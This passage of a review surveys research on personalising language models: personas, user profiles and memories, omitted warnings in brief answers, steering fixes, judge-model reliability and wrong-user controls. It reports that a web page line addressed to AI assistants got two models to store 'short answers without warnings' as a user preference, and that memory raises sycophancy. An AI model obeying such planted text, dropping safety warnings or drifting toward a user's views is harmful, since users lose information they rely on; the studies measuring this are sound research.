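Their remedy, PRISM, uses a persona only where it helps. The model answers practice questions with and without the persona and picks the better answer. It then learns a LoRA adapter from the cases where the answer with the persona was better, and a gate that controls when the adapter is on. All three models kept their original MMLU scores, and their MT-Bench scores rose by 0.2 to 0.5.

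### Names and favourite colours

Expert personas did less damage in a larger study, *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Depending on the model and the type of expert, accuracy rose or showed no statistically significant change on 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks. On a task with 800 questions, a loss of two points could easily go undetected, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

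Irrelevant details also affected performance. The researchers gave the models one of 12 names or one of six favourite colours and compared the worst result in each group with the result for no persona. The difference was significant on 14 to 59 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the detail. Most of these differences were drops in performance, the largest of almost 30 points.

Picking the worst result exaggerates the problem. Even if names and colours had no effect, each would have a 2.5 per cent chance of producing a significant loss by luck. If the comparisons were independent, at least one of the 12 names would produce such a loss on 26 per cent of tasks, and at least one of the six colours on 14 per cent. The smaller figures could be luck, but 59 per cent is too high to be. A regression that used every name and colour also found a significant loss on average.

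Larger models were no less sensitive to these details. Telling a model to ignore them helped models with 70 billion parameters or more but made smaller ones worse.

### What a user's profile changes

Prompts can also describe the user instead of the model. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a user profile, retrieved memories, both or neither. The profile listed ten attributes, such as age, profession and health. The memories were conversations on a related subject that didn't contain the answer to the question being asked. Adding a profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3 per cent on questions about mathematics, common sense and general knowledge.

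The study also measured three other effects. The table gives averages over the 13 models, on scales where 100 is best.

| Measure | Neither | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out irrelevant personal details | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Share of useful options mentioned | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Doesn't drift toward the user's views | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

The profile did more harm than the memories on all three measures, and adding memories to the profile made little further difference. For the second measure, Wang and colleagues pooled the models' answers to 100 requests for advice and marked which options would be useful to each of 50 users. With a profile, the models left out more than half of the useful options. The omissions depended partly on the user's gender, age and health.

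These scores don't all measure harm. The second gives no credit for leaving out options that would be useless to the user, though personalised advice is largely meant to do this. For the third, a judge model compared the reply with an impersonal one and lowered the score if the reply had moved toward the user's preferences, so it may penalise changes that the user would welcome. Wang and colleagues accept that some of these changes are desirable, depending on what the assistant is for.

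### When a user's history changes the facts

A model can also answer a factual question correctly without the user's history but get it wrong after reading that history. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, call this a personalisation-induced hallucination. Their benchmark, PFQABench, has 500 questions that need the user's history and 500 factual ones that don't. As they added more of the history to the prompt, all three models they tested got fewer factual questions right.

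In a simulation, larger models then taught facts to small models that played the users. The small models' final answers were 10.5 per cent less accurate on average when the teacher had the user's history. People might notice mistakes that a small model doesn't, and the questions and histories came from benchmarks. The results therefore show that a history can mislead a model, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

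Sun and colleagues attribute the errors to overlap between the directions that represent user preferences and those that represent facts. They found that the history changed the model's final-layer activations more when the answer was wrong than when it was right. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because a model that gives a different answer will have different activations whatever the cause.

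### Short answers that leave out warnings

A reply can be accurate and still leave out something the user needs. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested for such omissions in 100 scenarios involving everyday decisions. In one, a user with a petrol generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain. Each scenario has two or three critical points, such as the danger of carbon monoxide indoors. An answer failed if two judge models agreed that at least one critical point was missing.

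The table gives the percentage of answers that failed. In the second column, the model's memory also includes the user's preference for short, simple answers. In the last three columns, the memory includes both this preference and her tendency to get anxious, and she also asks the model to keep it simple.

| Model | No preference | Prefers short answers | All three cues | With an instruction | Key points first |
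|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16 | 64 | 68 | 58 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 23 | 47 | 31 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9 | 27 | 37 | 26 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 14 | 23 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 12 | 26 | 26 | 17 |

Storing one sentence in memory roughly tripled the failure rate in most models. Between 78 and 96 per cent of the incomplete answers contained no sign that anything was missing, though the judges often disagreed about what counted as a sign.

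The preference also affected the models' answers about 20 choices that depend on the user's values, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. The models almost always explained the trade-off without the preference, but when it was present, Gemini picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 38 per cent of answers and DeepSeek did so in 33 per cent.

Most of the loss came from answers getting shorter. Gemini's median answer shrank from 482 words to 38. Across all the models, answers written with a memory cue were 14 percentage points more likely to miss a critical point, but only 3 percentage points more likely when Cahyono compared answers of the same length.

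A stored preference can come from a source other than the user. When a web page contained a line telling AI assistants that the user wanted short answers without warnings, two of the models saved this as the user's preference every time.

The study doesn't show that anyone would come to harm. Language models wrote and checked the scenarios, and no expert reviewed the critical points. When another model played the user and made a plan from each answer, the short-answer preference did not lead to worse plans. But that model could fill gaps in the answers from its own knowledge, which a person might not be able to do.

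### A hard case

Suppose Ruth has asked for short answers and later asks whether she can take ibuprofen with warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The model could reply "Best avoided," or it could reply "No, unless your doctor has approved it. Together they can cause serious bleeding. Ask a pharmacist which painkiller is safe for you."

Both replies are short, but only the second mentions the risk. Ruth presumably asked for short answers to save time, and she didn't ask to take more risks. Her preference is about style, so it should affect how the model words the warning, not whether it gives one.

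The model should still leave out some detail because Ruth prefers short answers. A full account would explain how each drug works and list many rarer side effects, and she would have good reason to be annoyed by it. One way to separate adaptation from harm is to ask whether she would object if she learned what the model had left out. She wouldn't miss the explanation of how the drugs work, but she would probably be angry about the missing warning about bleeding. If she were a pharmacist, she might not need that warning either, but then the model would be leaving it out because of her knowledge, not her preference for short answers.

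Cahyono's last two columns show results for two ways to keep important information in the answer. The first is an instruction never to leave out information that could change the user's decision, and to admit when details have been left out. Most models responded by admitting omissions more often than by including the missing information. The second method worked better in four of the five models. The model first lists one to three essential points without seeing the preference, then writes a short answer that must include them. This requires one extra call to the model, and every model still left out more than it did with no preference.

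### The reasoning behind advice

Many requests for advice have no right answer, so researchers can't measure a loss of accuracy on them. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead measured changes in the model's stated reasoning. The researchers chose 422 questions on subjects such as careers, ethics and money. Three human annotators judged that the answers to these questions shouldn't depend on who is asking. The researchers then added one fact about the user, such as age, occupation or a disability.

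A language model labelled each step of the reasoning with one of 11 kinds of value, from four groups: social, practical, protective and personal. The researchers compared the sequence of labels with the one for the same question without the fact. If the labels change from "protective, practical, practical" to "personal, practical, practical", one of the three differs and the drift is 0.33.

All ten kinds of fact changed the reasoning of all four models, by about 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations on one of the study's two measures. Disability and being transgender usually had some of the largest effects. Meaningless additions, such as extra punctuation, had no significant effect.

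This control is too weak to show that the models were reacting to the user's identity, because "I have a disability" introduces a new subject and extra punctuation doesn't. An irrelevant sentence, such as one about the weather, would be a better control. The measure also doesn't show whether the new reasoning is worse, and the final answers often remained plausible. Fang and colleagues call the drift a risk signal, not direct evidence of harm. For Ruth, it is a reason to check whether advice about a dispute at work changes when her profile mentions her age.

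### Agreement and the model's role

Stored memories can also make a model more likely to agree with a user who is wrong. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) tested several memory systems and found that adding memory roughly doubled the rate of sycophantic failures. When a user asks a factual question, software that retrieves text by similarity may give the model her own opinion on the same subject, and the model may then repeat it as the answer.

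Wang and colleagues showed that the content of a preference can determine which side the model takes. When they reversed the preference in a user's profile, 94.8 per cent of the responses they examined switched to the opposite side. They examined only responses that already took the user's side, so the rate would be lower for ordinary requests.

The effect also depends on the model's role. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* compared nine models' replies with and without a description of the user. The table shows how often a judge model rated the personalised reply higher on each measure, so 50 per cent means no difference.

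| Measure | Personal advice | Moral judgement | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings | 65.8% | 63.8% | – |
| Hedges or defers | 70.0% | 68.3% | – |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% | – |
| Is open to the user's position | – | – | 70.4% |

Personalisation made the models' advice warmer, but they also challenged the user's framing more often. In debates, they became more open to the user's view. The paper concludes that personalisation increases a model's independence when it gives advice and reduces it in debates. Longer prompts don't explain the change in debates, because adding neutral text to one model's prompt had no effect. In ten-turn debates, that model changed sides more often when arguments drew on the user's supposed personal experience, but not when it was given a description of the user.

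Neither result is clearly good or bad behaviour. In the debates, the models held assigned positions, and being open to another view on a disputed question can be reasonable. When giving personal advice, the models often challenged the framing of the question by citing the user's traits. Telling an anxious user that her problem is really her anxiety may count as independence, but it could be wrong and unwelcome. The traits in this study were random, so they often had nothing to do with the question.

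The user's disagreement changed the models' answers to factual questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but personalisation did not systematically make the models more sycophantic. This doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues, because a description of someone's age and personality is less likely to suggest a wrong answer than a long chat history is.

### Choosing memories by relevance

One remedy is to keep unsuitable memories out of the answer. Feng and colleagues' method, described earlier, does this by considering how the user worded her request. Its reported success with a commercial assistant's bad replies makes the improvement look larger than it was, because a plain prompt already handled 55 per cent of individual preferences correctly on the same cases, compared with 83 per cent for the new method. On their own benchmark, the share of requests for which the model handled every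 preference correctly rose from 1 to 24 per cent.

It is less clear whether asking the model to check relevance helps. In the commercial cases, a reminder to do so lowered the share of correctly handled preferences from 55 to 24 per cent. Wang and colleagues had more success when they made the model decide, before answering, whether it needed the profile and memories. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for leaving out irrelevant details about the user rose from 15.6 to 91.0. But the share of useful options it included rose only from 30.6 to 38.9 per cent, compared with 83.0 per cent when it had no information about the user.

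Zhang and colleagues filter retrieved memories before they are added to the prompt. Their filter, MemGate, is a small network with 9 million parameters. It processes each memory together with the request and weakens the parts of the memory's embedding that don't suit the task. In a personal assistant using GPT-4o-mini, the rate at which memories from one part of a user's life affected an unrelated task fell from 27.0 to 3.5 per cent. The score on a test of useful memory rose from 38.9 to 40.8, so the filter wasn't just discarding everything.

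A relevance filter wouldn't solve the problem with Ruth's drug question, however, because her preference for short answers is relevant to almost every request. The difficulty is deciding what the model may leave out to keep an answer short.

### Detecting distortion in the activations

Sun and colleagues leave the history in the prompt and correct its effect inside the model. Their method, Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering (FPPS), has three steps:

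1. Find the layer where adding the history most changes the probability of the correct answer.
2. Train a simple classifier on that layer's activations to estimate p, the probability that the history is distorting the facts.
3. Use p to decide how to change the activation.

Let h be the activation with the history and v the difference the history makes, so that h − v is the activation without it. The hard version removes the history's effect when p reaches a threshold τ:

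h′ = h − v if p ≥ τ, and h′ = h otherwise

The soft version always steers, by an amount that depends on p:

h′ = h + γ(p − 0.5)s

Here, s is the mean activation for factual questions minus the mean for personal ones, and γ sets the steering strength. With γ = 2, a p of 0.9 adds 0.8s and pushes the model toward factual answers, while a p of 0.2 subtracts 0.6s and makes it rely more on the history. The mixed version uses soft steering below the threshold and removes the history's effect above it.

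The table gives the percentage of correct answers on PFQABench when the prompt includes retrieved history.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, personal | Llama-3.1-8B, factual | Qwen2.5-14B, personal | Qwen2.5-14B, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History only | 35.6 | 8.8 | 38.8 | 30.0 |
| Hard | 25.6 | 80.8 | 34.0 | 80.8 |
| Soft | 36.0 | 31.2 | 37.6 | 32.8 |
| Mixed | 34.8 | 80.4 | 36.0 | 80.0 |

The mixed version recovered most of the factual answers and lost only 1 to 3 points on personal questions. Soft steering alone helped Qwen little, and it helped Llama much less than the hard version did, so nearly all of the gain came from removing the history's effect.

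It isn't clear that the classifier detects distortion. Sun and colleagues trained it to separate factual questions where the history hurt the answer from personal questions where it helped. The classifier could do this just by recognising whether a question is about the user. If so, an operator could get a similar benefit by leaving the history out of the prompt for factual questions, which would also work with models whose activations the operator can't access.

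Neither approach suits a question that is both personal and factual. If Ruth asks whether ibuprofen is safe with "my tablets", the model needs her history, which records that she takes warfarin. Removing the history's effect could remove the fact that the warning depends on.

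## How metrics, judge models and people measure the result

Researchers can't look up whether an email sounds like Ruth or whether advice suits her, so they rely on indirect measures. Each can give a high score to a reply that doesn't fit the user.

### Word overlap and style embeddings

As the LaMP results showed, a model can raise its overlap score by guessing what the user said, regardless of style. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) cites earlier work in which overlap scores failed to distinguish good conversational replies from random ones. Scores based on style embeddings depend less on content, but a model can raise them by copying the exemplar.

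*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of measure, along with judge models, on 636 sets of texts from eight kinds of writing. Each measure had to pick which of two texts was closer in style to a reference text. In the easiest version, the wrong text was a different kind of writing, such as a news report instead of a song lyric. In the second, the wrong text was the same kind of writing but by a different author. In the third, a model wrote both texts for the same request, one with a sample of the author's writing and one without. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would score 50. BLEU counts shared words and short phrases.

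| Measure | Different kind of writing | Different author | With or without a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 86.9 | 70.0 | 63.1 |
| METEOR | 78.3 | 65.4 | 54.7 |
| StyleDistance (a style embedding) | 92.6 | 66.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 96.1 | 80.7 | 67.8 |

Every measure did worst on the third version, which is the closest to real use. StyleDistance rated the two texts almost equally similar to the reference, with an average difference of 0.01, compared with 0.19 in the first version. GPT-4.1's lead over BLEU was not statistically significant. A majority vote of five overlap and embedding scores did about as well as GPT-4.1, at 68.2 per cent.

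Jangra and colleagues acknowledge that the writing sample may not have brought the model closer to the author's style, in which case there was no improvement for the measures to detect. Either way, a small difference in these scores is weak evidence that one method fits a user better than another.

Different measures can also give nearly unrelated scores. On LaMP's headline-generation task, *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.10 between a judge model's scores and ROUGE. It concludes that judge models fail at stylistic personalisation, but ROUGE is also a poor measure of style, so the low correlation doesn't show which measure is wrong.

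### Questionnaires given to a model

A model's answers to a personality questionnaire are a poor guide to its behaviour. Its ratings are also unreliable when it plays a user and rates a conversation. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) had models play users and rate four aspects of each turn from 1 to 5, such as progress toward the user's goal. In 8 to 82 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, none of the four ratings ever changed. Such ratings can look like a stable opinion when the model is just repeating itself. Versions of the rating task that described each point on the scale and required evidence for each rating produced unchanging ratings in at most 6 per cent of conversations, but the researchers tested those versions on different models.

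### Judge models that are consistent but biased

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judge models. The faults they found could affect any comparison of two replies, though their three benchmarks don't concern personalisation.

Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were almost perfectly repeatable, scoring about 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time. But the order of the responses strongly influenced both. An unbiased judge that sees every pair in both orders picks the first response half the time, and these two were off by 19 and 12.5 percentage points. Showing each pair in both orders reveals this bias, which repeating the test in the same order cannot do. A judge that always picked the first of two emails would be perfectly repeatable, but its verdicts would not measure how well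 either email matched Ruth's style.

Judges in this study had a negligible preference for longer responses, with correlations of about 0.01 or less. They followed only one set of judging instructions, so the preference might be stronger with others.

### Correcting for chance

Two raters will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases in which they agree and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. Suppose Ruth and a judge model agree on 85 per cent of pairs. If each prefers the personalised reply half the time, chance agreement is 50 per cent and κ is 0.70. If each prefers it 90 per cent of the time, chance agreement rises to 82 per cent (0.9² + 0.1²) and κ falls to 0.17.

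On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with human experts 79 to 85 per cent of the time, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, but chance can't explain all of it. They estimate chance agreement at about a third, which would give a κ of 0.78 at 85 per cent agreement. Their raw figure leaves out pairs that people rated as ties, while κ apparently includes them, so much of the gap probably comes from how judges handle ties. Handling ties well matters for personalisation because two replies often suit a user equally well.

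The choice of correction for chance agreement can also change the result. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026), people chose which of two rewrites sounded more like the original writer. Their agreement was 0.30 with one correction and 0.10 with another. The second score was lower because people preferred the same method on nearly every item, and that correction heavily discounts agreement when one answer dominates.

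A judge also needs testing on the kind of question it will be used for. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, where the judge predicts which response people prefer, but second to last on JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct.

### Why clear rubrics make agreement easier

Judge models can agree very closely with people when both are given a list of what the user wants. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) used 2,830 questions, each with a rubric listing about five things the user wanted from the answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that followed the rubric and one that avoided it. Human raters and a judge model, both using the rubric, favoured the same answer in 97.5 per cent of pairs. They favoured opposite answers in only nine pairs, and most of the other disagreements were ties in the judge's scores. A judge choosing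 at random would have agreed with the raters about half the time, so the judge model's agreement after correcting for chance (κ) would be about 0.95.

A rubric replaces a hard question with several easy ones. People can reasonably disagree about whether Ruth would like an email to her landlord, but they can check whether it sets a deadline for the repair. The pairs also made the task easy, since people rated the answers that followed the rubric about 4.9 for personal fit on a five-point scale and the others about 1.5.

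The best model chose the intended answer at most 76 per cent of the time without the rubric and 98 to 99 per cent of the time with it, so the hard part is finding out what the user wants. Giving models the user's raw history instead of a rubric made them less accurate.

Even the 76 per cent doesn't show that the models knew anything about the user, because they had no information about her. Ma and colleagues attribute the figure to the overlap between personal rubrics and what makes any answer good. They also claim the two answers differ only in personal fit, but their raters scored the rejected answers about half a point lower for helpfulness. The close agreement shows that a judge model can apply a checklist much as a rater does, but nobody asked the users which answer they preferred.

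### Apt and inapt use of personal information

A judge often has to work out from a user's history what the reply should have taken into account. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 403 synthetic scenarios. In one, a user first wants only online options and later prefers a mix of online and in-person ones. A reply can use the new preference correctly, ignore it or keep following the old one. The judge reads the full history and decides whether the reply uses personal information appropriately, too little or too much.

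The table gives the percentage of errors that two people and four judge models recognised in 100 of the scenarios. "Misapplied" errors include using outdated information or giving a preference the wrong weight. The last column gives the percentage of correct replies that the people and judge models wrongly rejected.

| Judge | Too little | Too much | Misapplied | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
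| People, average | 94.4 | 56.3 | 81.3 | 5.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 26.0 |
| GLM-5 | 58.3 | 60.0 | 54.2 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 54.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0 | 32.5 | 29.2 | 1.0 |

People were much better than the models at noticing that a reply had ignored something relevant. Across the full benchmark, the models labelled 26.6 per cent of the replies that used too little personal information as using too much. A developer who trusted these labels would remove personal information from a system that already used too little. Highlighting the relevant parts of the history helped the models only slightly, so their main difficulty was deciding how those parts should affect the reply.

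Kimi detected more cases of excessive personalisation than people did, but it rejected a quarter of the correct replies. These figures are rough because there were only two human judges. People may mind an unnecessary personal detail less than the benchmark's designers do.

Judge models picked the correct reply over a faulty one in 89.0 per cent of pairs when they compared the two directly, but gave the correct reply the higher score in only 63.0 per cent when they scored each reply separately. An operator checking a live assistant usually has only one reply to judge.

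### Evaluators with and without the profile

A judge with no information about Ruth might mark down a list of vegetarian dinners for lack of variety. Hong and colleagues measured this effect using 1,000 requests based on real conversations with a Chinese AI assistant. Seven assistants answered each request with and without a short profile covering the user's age, region, education, stage of life, type of device, use of AI and feedback habits. The evaluator was a reward model, trained to predict which reply a person will prefer.

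| What the evaluator saw | Preferred the unpersonalised reply |
|---|---|
| No profile | 62.5% |
| A scrambled profile | about 59% |
| The user's true profile | 54.8% |

Seeing the user's true profile lowered the evaluator's preference for unpersonalised replies by 7.7 points. Scrambling the profile removed 57 per cent of this shift, so more than half depended on the profile matching the user. An evaluation that hides the profile can therefore underrate personalisation, although even with the profile, the evaluator preferred the unpersonalised reply more often than not.

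No user saw the personalised replies, so these results don't show that users dislike them. The reward model had learned from cases in which someone asked for a new reply, and the researchers assumed that the new one was better. The profiles also didn't include users' tastes or goals. They were most useful at the start of a conversation, when the assistant had little other information. The informed evaluator preferred the personalised reply 50.2 per cent of the time at that point, compared with 41.2 per cent when the assistant could also read earlier messages.

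The researchers checked the reward model against 800 pairs with a recorded user preference. It predicted the preference correctly 76.9 per cent of the time without the profile and 81.9 per cent with it. General-purpose judge models were correct only 55 to 65 per cent of the time without the profile. Adding the profile helped them mainly with style, the kind of preference a conversation is least likely to reveal.

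### Simulated users

Researchers can also have a language model play the user, which is cheaper than recruiting people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative. They supplied all their information at once and rarely objected to mistakes, so the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also rated the assistant more favourably than people did. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators.

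The people in this study were also playing customers, so the study doesn't show how well a model can simulate someone with her own preferences. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real and simulated users in coding and writing tasks. Combining simulators whose behaviours complement each other narrowed the gap.

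How a simulated user responds can greatly affect the result. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025), an assistant had to discover a user's hidden preferences through conversation. GPT-4o-mini satisfied all the preferences in 64 per cent of patent summaries when the user only answered questions, and in every summary when the user could also comment on drafts. Language models played the user, the assistant and the judge, and the researchers used three more models to check the judge.

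### Who is entitled to judge

The right judge depends on what the researchers claim. A stranger can count the exclamation marks in Ruth's emails, and a pharmacist can check a warning about her tablets, but only Ruth can say whether she likes a playlist.

It is harder to decide who should judge style, because a stranger with samples of Ruth's writing can judge a resemblance but may miss what she would notice. In the study by Jangra and colleagues, human raters agreed with one another on style 64 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent on content. *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models* (2023) found that a judge model ranked text generators more accurately than human raters did, although the paper partly assumed what the correct ranking was. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert writers judged which excerpts were closest in style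 to an original but never judged their own work. That rule prevents favouritism, but a test of whether a model sounds like Ruth would benefit from including her judgement.

Strangers can sometimes predict a user's choice well. In *UXBench Pro*, people who hadn't seen the profile identified the user's preferred reply 82.7 per cent of the time. The researchers had people verify the pairs first, which may have removed some of the harder ones.

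The next table shows who or what judged some of the main results on personalisation.

| Result | Judged by |
|---|---|
| StyleVector's gains on LaMP and LongLaMP | Word overlap with the user's real texts |
| A3S's advantage over TinyStyler | Style embeddings and third-party raters |
| Advice that reflects a user's values | A judge model, with third-party raters for some replies |
| Warnings lost from short answers | Judge models |
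| Judge and raters agreeing in *Personalized RewardBench* | Third-party raters with a rubric |
| Preference for unpersonalised replies in *UXBench Pro* | A reward model |
| Discovery of hidden preferences | A judge model, with a simulated user |
| Chatbots steered between budget and luxury | The 14 people who used them |

Only the last of these results includes ratings from the people the model adapted its replies to. Even their ratings aren't decisive, because people may also like flattery or an answer that leaves out a warning.

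## Whether the model has captured this user

Ruth's approval of a reply doesn't by itself show that someone has personalised the model to her. That claim depends on six premises:

1. The model's output changed.
2. The output moved toward what Ruth would write, choose or want.
3. Ruth's own information caused the move.
4. The effect holds for new users and new tasks.
5. The model's other abilities survived.
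6. Ruth, or a judge who knows enough about her, can recognise that the output suits her.

Results for new users are relevant to a claim about Ruth, because researchers test a method on a sample of people and infer that it will work for her. That inference is weak if the method has worked only for people whose data helped to train it.

The usual benchmarks test the first two premises and little else.

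| Premise | How LaMP and LongLaMP test it |
|---|---|
| The output changed | Scores with and without the user's history |
| It moved toward the user | Match with the user's real label, or words shared with her real text |
| Her information was the cause | Not part of the standard scores |
| It holds for new users and tasks | New users in some versions, with each task scored separately |
| Other abilities survived | Not tested |
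| Someone can recognise it | Not tested |

Kumar and colleagues split the LongLaMP data in two ways. In the user setting, the training users and test users are different people. In the temporal setting, the model trains on people's earlier texts and is tested on their latest ones. The temporal setting resembles a product with returning users, but it can't show whether a method works for someone new.

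### What a gain over no history shows

A user's history can improve a model's predictions without the model learning her tastes, as Gupta (2026) explains in *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*. Researchers often conclude from such an improvement that the model has learned them. Suppose Ruth gives half of all films 4.5 out of 5 and the other half 3.5. A model that predicts 3 every time will be wrong by 1 point on average. If it learns only her average rating from her history, it will predict 4 every time and be wrong by 0.5. That halves its error, but it still can't tell which films she prefers.

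Gupta tested whether the model had captured individual users by shuffling each user's past ratings among the items that user had rated. This keeps the user's average rating but breaks the link between ratings and items. When Qwen3-4B predicted how people would rate coats, its average error was 1.69 with no history, 1.22 with a shuffled history and 1.07 with the real one. About three quarters of the improvement therefore didn't depend on which coats the user had liked. The error with no history was also high, since guessing 3 every time would have given an error of 1.24.

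Shuffling clearly increased the error for both models that Gupta tested on coats. On films the increase was small, and the intervals included zero. Even the result for coats may not reflect individual taste, because some coats appeal to nearly everyone.

### The wrong-user control and its flaw

Shuffling Ruth's ratings doesn't hide that she is a generous rater, so it can't show whether the model needed her history in particular. A wrong-user control tests this by replacing her history with another user's and measuring how much the results worsen.

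Swapping in another user's history also changes the topic. Ruth's old emails are about leases, boilers and appointments, while a stranger's might be about football. If the model writes a worse email to her landlord after the swap, the cause may be that it lacks examples of her habits, or only that it lacks emails about boilers. The stranger's history may also mislead the model, so part of the drop in quality may come from adding the wrong history rather than removing hers.

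Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of User Profile*, tried to separate the effect of topic from that of the person by searching other people's records for those most relevant to each request. These records helped on two of six LaMP tasks and hurt on four, while relevant records from the user's own history helped on almost all of them. They conclude that personal information matters more than similarity of topic. But the other people's records probably didn't match the topic closely, because the search covered only a random sample as large as an average user's history. A hundred of Ruth's emails probably include several about her flat, whereas a hundred emails by strangers may include none.

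### Grading the control

In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) matched the histories much more closely. They used LaMP-2's original news task, in which a model predicts which of 15 categories a user would give an article. A small trained network compressed six of the user's past articles into eight vectors. A frozen Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters then received these vectors through trained adapters.

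They trained this system three times on users' own histories, then tested it with several replacements:

- **A random user's history** is the standard wrong-user control.
- **A similar user's history** comes from a real person whose articles have similar embeddings.
- **A composite history** consists of six articles by other people, chosen so that their average embedding is as close as possible to the user's. A stricter version also matches the category of each article.

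They also trained a separate version of the system without any history.

| History supplied | Accuracy | Points below own history |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.36% | – |
| Composite, matched on categories and similarity | 78.44% | 0.9 |
| Composite, matched on similarity | 78.19% | 1.2 |
| None, in training or testing | 77.09% | 2.3 |
| The user's own category labels, without text | 76.66% | 2.7 |
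| A similar user's | 75.78% | 3.6 |
| Hidden during testing only | 74.54% | 4.8 |
| A random user's | 69.24% | 10.1 |
| A random user's category labels, without text | 67.95% | 11.4 |

The user's own history added 2.3 points over a model trained without history. Hiding the history only during testing made the gain look like 4.8 points, because a model that always had a history in training does badly without one. The 2.3-point figure better measures what the history contributes, since an operator who didn't want to store histories could train a model without them.

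Replacing the user's history with a random user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, to 7.9 points below the model trained without history. The right history had therefore added only 2.2 points over that model, and the rest of the drop came from the misleading history. Accuracy can fall sharply in a wrong-user control even when the right history helps only a little.

Topic explains much of the drop. When Romanova and colleagues supplied only the six category labels, replacing the user's labels with a random user's lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, which is 86 per cent of the gap between the user's full history and a random user's. The model wasn't just choosing the most common category in the history, because that rule would have been right only 43.6 per cent of the time.

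The strict composite came within 0.9 points of the user's own history, although it mixed articles by nearly six different people on average. Even this gap may not be real. One calculation gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.1 to 1.8 points, but another gives −0.3 to 2.1, which includes zero.

However, matching on categories may remove something personal. If Ruth files articles about rent under "money" where most people choose "politics", her labels reflect her own judgement. A composite chosen to have the same labels on similar articles would reproduce that judgement, so the 0.9 points may understate what her information contributes.

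### Users the model has not seen

In the main experiment, 314 of the 323 test users had also supplied training examples, so the model might have learned to recognise a user's history and recall that user's usual answers. To check this, Romanova and colleagues divided the users into two halves, trained on each half and tested on both. The table gives the advantage of the user's own history in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals.

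| Own history compared with | Users seen in training | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden history | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| A random user's | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| A similar user's | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Composite | 0.6 (−0.6 to 2.0) | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.5) |
| Composite, matched on categories | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |

For unseen users, the advantage of their own history over a similar user's was small and may be zero, but the advantage over a random user's history was still 7.9 points. A researcher who ran only the standard control, which uses a random user's history, would have reported strong personalisation for these people.

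Another result fits the idea that the model recognises histories. The researchers trained a version in which they consistently replaced each user's history with that of one similar user. This version was nearly as accurate as the normal one (78.9 per cent), but its accuracy fell to 76.1 per cent when users were then given their own histories. The model may have used the borrowed history to identify the user, or it may have learned from the content of the borrowed articles. This experiment can't separate the two explanations.

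Personal history may still help with unseen users, because each model trained on only half the users and the intervals for these results include a benefit of about 2 points. In a small film-tagging test, which the researchers ran only once, unseen users' own histories also did no better than other people's.

### How far this applies to steering

This study covers classification with trained adapters, not steering vectors or writing style. A difference-in-means vector computed from Ruth's emails can't have memorised other users, because it isn't trained on them. But researchers may still choose the vector's layer and strength using the same people they later test it on. The problem with topic could be just as serious for a style vector, since it can also pick up content.

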